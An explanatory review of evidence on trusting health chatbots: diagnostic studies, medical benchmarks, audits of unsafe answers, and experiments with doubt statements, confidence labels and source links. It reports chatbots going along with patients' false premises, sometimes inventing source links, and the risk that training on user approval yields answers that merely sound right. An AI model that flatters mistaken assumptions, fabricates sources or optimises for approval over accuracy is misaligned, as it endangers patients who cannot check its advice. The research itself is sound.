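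Simulated patients are a poor substitute for people in this kind of test. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above what people managed. The simulated patients' scores barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult, and for naming conditions they did not predict it at all. A newer model that does well with simulated patients may therefore still do badly with real ones.

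One trial with a newer model could answer the question more directly. According to a listing by Syfrah, participants read one of 48 short cases, name up to three possible causes and choose how soon to seek care. They then look the case up with either DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, or a search engine, and answer again. Because everyone answers twice, the researchers can see whether the tool changed a wrong decision into a right one or the reverse, as Xu and colleagues could with moles. They also gave the same cases to 33 experienced general physicians and to four models working alone, including the reasoning models GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-r1, which shows how much worse a model performs when a lay person uses it.

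## Are today's chatbots accurate enough to deserve the trust?

Chatbots that interview the patient first now identify possible diagnoses about as well as doctors who have the same information. The evidence that they can judge how soon a patient should get care is much weaker, and most consumer chatbots don't interview the patient first.

Most of the rating studies used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI replaced long ago, so defenders of chatbots have a serious reply to the worry about overtrust. Airline passengers can't check a pilot's calculations, but they reasonably trust pilots because pilots are nearly always right. If current chatbots are as accurate as the doctors people can reach, trusting the chatbots is reasonable too, even for people who can't spot mistakes.

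The GPT-3 experiment supports this reasoning. If lay readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in that experiment, but the chatbot was right 95% of the time, about 95.4% of the answers they accepted would be right. Their own judgment would add almost nothing, but they would hardly need it because so few of the chatbot's answers would be wrong.

The reply assumes that chatbots are that accurate and that an average describes the risk for each person who asks. The second assumption is harder to defend.

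### A hundred patients at a Boston clinic

The best evidence from real care comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which tested AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because the replies had become too slow.

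Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's list of possible diagnoses read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 55 (56%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, in its top three for 73 (75%) and in its top seven for 88 (90%).

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patient's doctor without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

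This is an impressive result for a chatbot that could not examine patients, but the doctors' diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's. The clinic sent doctors AMIE's transcript before the appointment, and they reported reading it in 44 of the 60 surveys they returned. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses may have improved the doctors' own diagnoses or biased them towards AMIE's. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference standard was the judgment of a doctor who had often read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was slightly lower, but still high, in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

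A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if AMIE's advice might cause harm. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Physicians stepped in three times without stopping the chat, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date.

Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so the study included few emergencies. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, and anyone without a computer. The study therefore shows that AMIE can handle ordinary complaints under supervision, but it provides little evidence on whether AMIE would send the right people to hospital.

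Fewer than half of the patients rated AMIE as honest and trustworthy, but most of the others were neutral, and fewer than 10% rated it unfavourably on this or any other item. In interviews, patients said they would use such a chatbot for primary care questions but not for emergencies. Their caution seems about right for a system whose first suggested diagnosis was correct 56% of the time.

### Symptom interviews in the Fitbit app

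In *SymptomAI*, a much larger study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a Gemini-based research chatbot through the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. Of the 13,917 people who described their symptoms to it, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider.

For 517 of these cases, two clinicians each read the conversation and wrote a list of possible diagnoses. Another clinician then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them, and put SymptomAI's first in more than half of the cases. Chance alone would have put it first in a third. SymptomAI's list was also more likely than a clinician's to include the diagnosis the person had reported (odds ratio 2.56). When only one of the two lists included that diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time.

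The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they could only read the chatbot's conversations with participants. A doctor who saw the patient would have asked different questions and done an examination. The accuracy figures also relied on the diagnoses participants said their doctors had given them, and only 9% of participants reported one. If SymptomAI wrongly reassured someone who then never saw a doctor, that case would not appear in the accuracy figures.

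The most useful result for people who use ordinary chatbots comes from Breda and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to one of five versions of SymptomAI. In the plain version, Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to whatever the person chose to say. The other four asked follow-up questions to gather more information, and were on average 27.6% more accurate. They listed the right diagnosis in about 75% of cases, so the plain version must have done so in roughly 47% if the gain is in percentage points, or 59% if it is relative to the plain version.

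Asking questions helped, and it didn't matter much whether the chatbot followed a standard list of medical questions or chose its own. Breda and colleagues point out that most consumer chatbots let the user lead by default. The good results therefore come from a kind of conversation that most people don't have at home.

### How the newest models do on physician-written tests

*HealthBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of chatbots' health answers. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations, most of which a model generated. The language model GPT-4.1 then decides which criteria each reply meets.

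HealthBench no longer shows much about which chatbot is better. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models from November 2026, ran eight of them on HealthBench and dropped the test because it did not separate them well enough. *InclusionMed* dropped three other tests because scores were nearly perfect, but that was not its reason for dropping HealthBench.

The team kept HealthBench Professional, a harder version that uses 525 conversations with clinicians, and combined it with four other tests. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 49.1 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 48.9, and GPT-6 Astra scored 45.1. The tests include long tasks, such as processing insurance authorisations, where one missed step can count as failure, so a score near 50 doesn't mean that a model gets half of all medical questions wrong.

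None of the five tests is mainly about helping patients and the public, so this ranking of the newest models can't show how safely they answer a worried person at home. On HealthBench Professional, though, the ten best models all scored higher on communicating with patients, which lay readers can judge, than on clinical decisions, which they can't.

The criteria also have flaws. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the HealthBench Professional criteria combine several requirements. Splitting these criteria changed scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 points but did not change the ranking of the six models. Such tests are therefore better for ranking models than for estimating how often an answer is safe.

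*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Amazon, tested models in a situation closer to a patient's. Ten models each handled 1,200 conversations with simulated patients who wanted help with things like symptoms, appointments and prescriptions. Two other models scored the conversations using criteria that clinicians had reviewed.

The strongest models failed on clinical safety in only 1% to 3% of cases. On triage, which covers asking the right questions and recommending the right level of care, failure rates ranged from 12% for the strongest models to 68% for the weakest. The true triage failure rates may be higher, because conversations with little to triage automatically received 4 points out of 5, and 3 was enough to pass. The models often booked an appointment or handled a similar request without first checking whether the patient's symptoms were urgent.

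### Unsafe answers to short questions

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to each of four public chatbots in late 2024, with no further instructions. Fifteen physicians rated the answers. An answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, in 2026.

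| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | between 5% and 13% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Some of the unsafe answers could have killed someone. Gemini advised a mother with herpes to bottle-feed her baby milk from the affected breast, which can pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. GPT-4o suggested giving water to a constipated baby, without mentioning that water is dangerous for babies under six months. It also recommended gently shaking a child's head to get playdough out of the child's ear.

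Only one physician judged each answer, and physicians often disagree about harm, as the specialists in the Ludwigshafen study did. Some of the physicians' objections also depend on unlikely possibilities, such as the swallowed penny being a battery. The percentages are therefore rough, but the advice about the infected breast would be wrong no matter which physician rated it.

The audit in *BMJ Open* found worse results, partly because of its design. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's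 and 50% of Meta AI's, a gap of only four answers between Grok and Meta AI.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often chatbots answer ordinary questions badly. The models were also old, so the audit is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, the version available in November 2022.

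### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of the emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage advice for a study in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers in total. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was.

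ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in one asthma case it advised waiting even though its own explanation included early signs of respiratory failure.

The 52% figure is less reliable than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced it to just four of the 60 cases, each with 16 variations. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of the 64 answers: 28 of the 32 about asthma (88%) and 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis (16%).

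Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all 60, the models chose an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions of the cases. On the four emergencies, their results depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
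|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |

In every free-text miss, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a symptom or a blood test got worse. The original scale had no same-day option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the scorers recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe and doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed the emergency department at all.

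So ChatGPT Health probably doesn't miss half of all emergencies. But the replication did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and it did not address Mount Sinai's report that the chatbot's alerts for a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they planned to harm themselves. OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, erred on the side of caution in a similar triage test (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*), so under-triage isn't inevitable.

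### Errors collect where the question is incomplete

Newer models have replaced nearly all the models used in these tests. *InclusionMed* had already switched to Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 by November 2026.

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| AMIE at the Boston clinic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Breda and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash for the plain version |
| Draelos and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.0 and 3.1 |
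| Audit in *BMJ Open* | Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2, ChatGPT 3.5 |
| Test of ChatGPT Health | The product as it was in early 2026 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60 original cases | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Sambara and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three open models |

The newest models very likely make fewer errors than these. But a lower average error rate would not settle whether to trust them, because errors are more common on some questions than on others.

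The four chatbots tested by Draelos and colleagues tended to fail on the same questions. All four failed on nine of the 222 questions, when about two would be expected if each had made its mistakes at random. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions, compared with the 49 expected by chance. Part of this pattern may come from the physicians who rated the answers, since the same physician judged all four answers to a question and a strict one could have failed them all. But the nine questions also have in common that the right answer depends on facts the question leaves out, as in "How do you calm a racing heart?" and "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?" Bleeding in the first weeks of pregnancy has very different causes from bleeding in the last weeks.

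The triage cases show the same thing more directly, because half of them included measurements such as blood tests and half described only symptoms. Answering in free text, the six models chose an acceptable level of care in 84.7% of the cases with measurements and 72.6% of those without. When they had only symptoms, which are usually all a person writing from home can describe, they recommended too little care three times as often.

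In 60% of the models' free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a fair test would let the patient reply. Their criticism of the tests is right, but the safety of such advice still depends on the patient reading to the end, understanding what to check or report, and doing it.

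Patients' questions can also contain false assumptions. On 100 AskDocs questions with a mistaken premise, GPT-5 went along with the premise 73% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 60% of the time, although both usually pointed out the mistake somewhere in the reply. Sambara and colleagues looked closely at ten of the replies in which GPT-5 had corrected a mistake, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. Even when the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, GPT-5 went along with them on 60 of the 100 questions and Claude on 33.

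Such questions are so rare that they barely affect an average score. Sambara and colleagues found them in only about 3.3% of the 33,090 usable exchanges. If GPT-5 handled all other questions perfectly and went along with 73% of these, its overall score would still be about 97.6%. But the woman with diabetes and a splinter in her red toe would face a 73% risk that it would go along with her question, and she would have no way of knowing that hers was one of the difficult ones.

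The comparison with the pilot fails here because a chatbot's accuracy depends on what the patient types, whereas passengers don't supply the instrument readings. The patients who most need a follow-up question often don't realise that they have left anything out.

Readers can't tell from the writing when a chatbot's answer is unreliable. Poor writing was the rarest problem that Draelos and colleagues recorded, and missing questions about the patient's history were the most common. A doctor's hurried reply at least looks hurried, but a chatbot's reply about a racing heart is as well organised as its reply about a blister. Readers therefore can't trust the chatbot less when it is less reliable, as they would need to for its average accuracy to protect them.

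### Compared with which doctor, and which search?

Chatbots' errors would matter less if doctors made them as often. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often physicians' answers are unsafe. They suggest that the rate is far below 5%, because doctors know the patient and can read the record, but they have no data for this. The Ludwigshafen specialists compared website doctors' replies with ChatGPT's and saw potential harm about three times as often in the doctors' replies. That result may not apply well to a patient's own doctor, but it does apply to the doctors many people can reach online.

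Doctors also do worse when information is missing. In the Fitbit study, the clinicians and SymptomAI were about equally accurate when the clinicians felt confident in their diagnoses. SymptomAI's lead came from conversations that left the clinicians unsure. Incomplete information may therefore be a reason to distrust text-message answers from doctors as well as answers from chatbots, and to prefer an appointment to either.

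Some of what counts as error, for both doctors and chatbots, is disagreement between physicians, so a chatbot that matched one good doctor perfectly would still fail some accuracy tests. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites an emergency department test in which physicians gave the same score for the final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. In the triage replication, a physician reviewed 15 contested answers and chose a level of care within the official range for only six of them.

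The closest figures for web search are for online symptom checkers. Earlier studies cited by Breda and colleagues found that these listed the right diagnosis in 20% to 40% of cases. SymptomAI's interviews did far better, though on different cases. But a chatbot can have more medical knowledge than a website without leaving its user better informed, as Bean and colleagues' experiment with invented illnesses showed.

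The answer therefore depends on what people would do otherwise. For someone who can't get an appointment for weeks, a chatbot that asks questions is probably a better guide to the likely causes of a symptom than anything else within reach. The case for trusting it over a doctor or nurse to decide whether a symptom can wait is much weaker. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that human clinicians currently "have the upper hand" in real triage. None of these studies tested chatbots' triage on patients who might have been facing an emergency, and the Boston clinic screened such patients out before they used AMIE.

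## What helps when readers cannot check an answer themselves?

In experiments, people made better decisions when a chatbot's answer included a statement of uncertainty or links to its sources, partly because they could look things up. Warnings about AI make people trust chatbots less, but nobody has shown that the warnings help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who cannot check an answer need someone else to check it, such as other patients, a doctor or the chatbot's developer.

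### How often people check

In Yun and Bickmore's survey, only 12 of the 63 chatbot users had cross-checked the health information they got. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 11% to 30%. If the questions about checking and following referred to the same advice, at least 18 of the 30 people who followed it had not checked it. People who wanted to check health information from the internet most often preferred to ask a health professional (40 of 132). Only 5 of 214 used an AI tool to check what they had found through search engines or health websites.

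People reported more careful habits in a much larger survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which asked 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly how they verify its answers on any subject. About 95% said they did so some of the time, which could mean checking as few as one answer in fifty, while 39 people said never and 14 said always. Only 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check.

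People also overstate how much they check. In an experiment with medical questions, described below, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

### Warnings about AI

Most chatbots carry a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller information works better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either this disclaimer alone or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. Each risk card named a risk, briefly explained it and gave an example health conversation, with a note on what was wrong with the reply. In one example, a user mentions "my partner" and the chatbot assumes a husband. Everyone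 then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT and rated their trust in AI for health information.

People who saw the cards rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the disclaimer (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Extra cards explaining how language models work made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

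The cards may have helped the people who knew least about language models. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least trusted the models most and were surest about when to rely on them. The cards brought the least informed people's trust closer to that of better-informed people. But the study measured knowledge with just two quiz questions. The effect might also fade, because participants rated their trust soon after reading about the risks.

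Readers can become more suspicious of answers without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In the GPT-3 experiment, 58% of the answers that lay readers accepted were accurate. If a warning made them reject one in ten of both the accurate and the inaccurate answers they would otherwise have accepted, the share would still be 58%. They would follow less bad advice, but also less good advice.

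With a better chatbot, the same warning would lead readers to reject more right answers. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, readers who reject one in ten of the answers they would otherwise have accepted reject about 21 right answers for every wrong one. That could still be worthwhile if they see a doctor instead, but not if they guess.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Participants' comments suggest why the cards did not raise confidence. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but did not change it for emotional companionship.

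### "I'm not sure, but…"

A chatbot can also express doubt within the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 American online workers and eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. Participants could use any resource they liked. One group had no AI answers, and the other three saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. In two of these three groups, half of the answers began by admitting doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

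The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| Group | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong | All eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

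These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last column is not exactly the average of the other two.

The first-person wording reduced people's reliance and improved their decisions. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, and their overall score rose by about nine points, a statistically significant gain. The four-point gain from the impersonal wording could be due to chance. Even with the first-person wording, people did no better than the group without AI.

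The researchers added the phrases expressing doubt at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. The first-person group also did better on wrong answers without such a phrase, getting 43.6% of those questions right compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no expressions of doubt. The phrases seem to have made people warier of the system as a whole. That wariness probably helped because participants could search the web, as the group without AI did for 93% of the questions. It would probably help less for people who can't find or understand a better source.

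An AI that is wrong half of the time is also a harsh test. The table allows a rough estimate of how accurate an AI has to be before its answers, given without any doubt, leave people better off than searching on their own. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and people react as they did here, the break-even point is where

88.5 × *p* + 33.0 × (1 − *p*) = 77.9 × *p* + 64.7 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 31.7 ÷ 42.3 ≈ 75%

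With the first-person wording, the AI would need to be right only about 58% of the time. The wording matters less as the AI improves. Based on the same figures, the gain from the first-person wording would be about three points if the AI were right 90% of the time.

Developers may still hesitate to have a chatbot express doubt in the first person, because it can make people less willing to use the system again. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people who saw first-person expressions of doubt rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no expressions of doubt.

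### Confidence scores and coloured words

Newer experiments have tried to show doubt more precisely, with less success. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini answers that were right half of the time. One group saw plain answers, another saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

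None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% with plain answers and between 61.7% and 64.8% with the displays. The red shading made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right ones (88%, compared with 82% for plain answers) and wrong ones (58%, compared with 47%). The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but with it they opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for plain answers, and searched the web less. Its neat layout may have made further checking seem unnecessary.

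Part of the problem is that the scores do not reliably show whether an answer is correct. The shading showed how improbable each word was according to the model, but a model can assign high probability to every word of a false sentence. For the other two displays, the researchers asked the model to state its own uncertainty, and such estimates are often overconfident. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to test what current methods produce.

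Readers also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

In the main experiment, 5,151 American AI users each read one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a medicine. The medical question was about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

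Among people who saw a confidence label, correct answers scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. Answers labeled high confidence also scored 3.77, and those labeled low confidence 3.62. The labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right, yet they affected perceived accuracy as much as correctness did. The two effects were roughly additive, so a wrong answer labeled high confidence would seem about as accurate as a right answer labeled low confidence. People rated the medical answers a little lower than the others, whatever the label. The experiment measured only impressions, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on a wrong answer.

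A confidence label could still be useful if it were reliable. Readers who can't check an answer can't check its label either, so the developer would have to make sure that answers marked 85% are right about 85% of the time on the kind of question the reader is asking.

### Links to sources

Links did better than scores in an experiment that was not about medicine. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw right and wrong AI answers, with or without an explanation and with or without three links.

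| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average for right and wrong answers. The scores are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong by themselves.

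The explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they helped people distinguish the two. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the comparison that matters in practice is between the second and fourth rows, where links added about four points.

People opened the links only about a quarter of the time, but 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI because a source contradicted it. Others took the mere presence of links as a sign that the answer was credible. The researchers had found the links in their study to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes invent links or misreport what a page says, and in those cases the links would mislead readers. A page about drug interactions is also harder to read than one about the population of Brazil.

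People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve wrong explanations did, than when it was consistent. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but its figures were 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Lay readers can therefore catch some errors by reading carefully, but careful reading would not have exposed ChatGPT's mistake about the swallowed toothpick, because nothing else in the reply contradicted it.

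### Asking other patients, another chatbot or a doctor

Some patients take a chatbot's answer to people who know the disease. Feng He (*Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, 2026) studied 337 discussions involving AI on House086, a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their caregivers. Most of those who brought up AI had used it for information, and others for a second opinion on their doctors' advice or for emotional support. About one in six felt overwhelmed by its answers.

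The forum's members seldom checked the AI's claims. In one case, a frightened patient posted medical reports that a chatbot had interpreted alarmingly. Members looked at the reports, reassured the patient and gave practical advice. Only one of them mentioned, briefly, that the AI might have misread the numbers. When members did discuss the AI, they expressed caution more often than approval, and they usually presented its answer as one opinion among several.

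This is a form of checking, though it mostly bypasses the chatbot. Experienced patients have seen many such reports, so they can judge them for themselves, which a lay reader at home usually can't. But the study did not establish whether the members' advice was correct. A language model made the classifications, and one researcher checked them all. The study also covers only people who brought the AI's answer to the forum, and someone a chatbot had wrongly reassured would have had little reason to post.

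Asking a second chatbot is quick, and comparing the answers might help a little, because a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four chatbots studied by Draelos and colleagues tended to fail on the same questions. Both chatbots will also lack any important fact that the reader leaves out of the question.

A doctor can ask for that fact or look it up in the record. This is the main advantage of having doctors review a chatbot's drafts before patients see them, though doctors miss errors too, and the Boston oncologists changed GPT-4's drafts very little. A doctor who reads the draft first may also anchor on it, as lay people seemed to do with the AI's verdicts on moles. Doctors could guard against this by deciding how urgently the patient needs care before they open the draft, which would give the patient two separate opinions.

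### Grading answers before anyone reads them

Developers can do some of the checking before a chatbot reaches the public. Their method matters because companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Lay ratings of medical answers are also barely related to accuracy. A chatbot trained only on users' approval could therefore learn to give answers that sound right whether or not they are accurate.

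OpenAI's HealthBench test scores replies against a checklist rather than by whether people approve of them. For each conversation, physicians list what a good reply should contain and what it should avoid, and give each item between −10 and 10 points. A grading model marks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. The final result is the average score across all conversations.

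Take the woman with diabetes who asked how to remove a splinter from her red toe. The following criteria are invented, but they have the form that HealthBench uses:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to go to an emergency department now | +10 |
| Explains that diabetes makes a foot infection more dangerous | +5 |
| Uses language that a person without medical training can follow | +3 |
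| Explains how to remove the splinter at home | −8 |

A perfect reply earns 18 points. A clear and friendly reply that mentions the danger of infection but then explains how to take out the splinter earns 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 points. A blunt reply that only tells her plainly to go to the emergency department earns 13 points, or 72%. A lay reader who wanted the splinter out might well have preferred the friendly reply.

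Having a model grade chatbot replies against set criteria uses medical knowledge that lay readers lack, and it can penalise omissions, which they rarely notice. The grades still depend on the quality of the criteria, and the grading model can misread a reply. If a developer trains a chatbot to satisfy the criteria, its replies may meet them without being easier to act on.

Physicians write the scoring criteria only for the conversations in the test. A high score makes a good answer more likely for a patient at home, but nobody has checked the reply that patient gets, for example when they haven't mentioned their diabetes.
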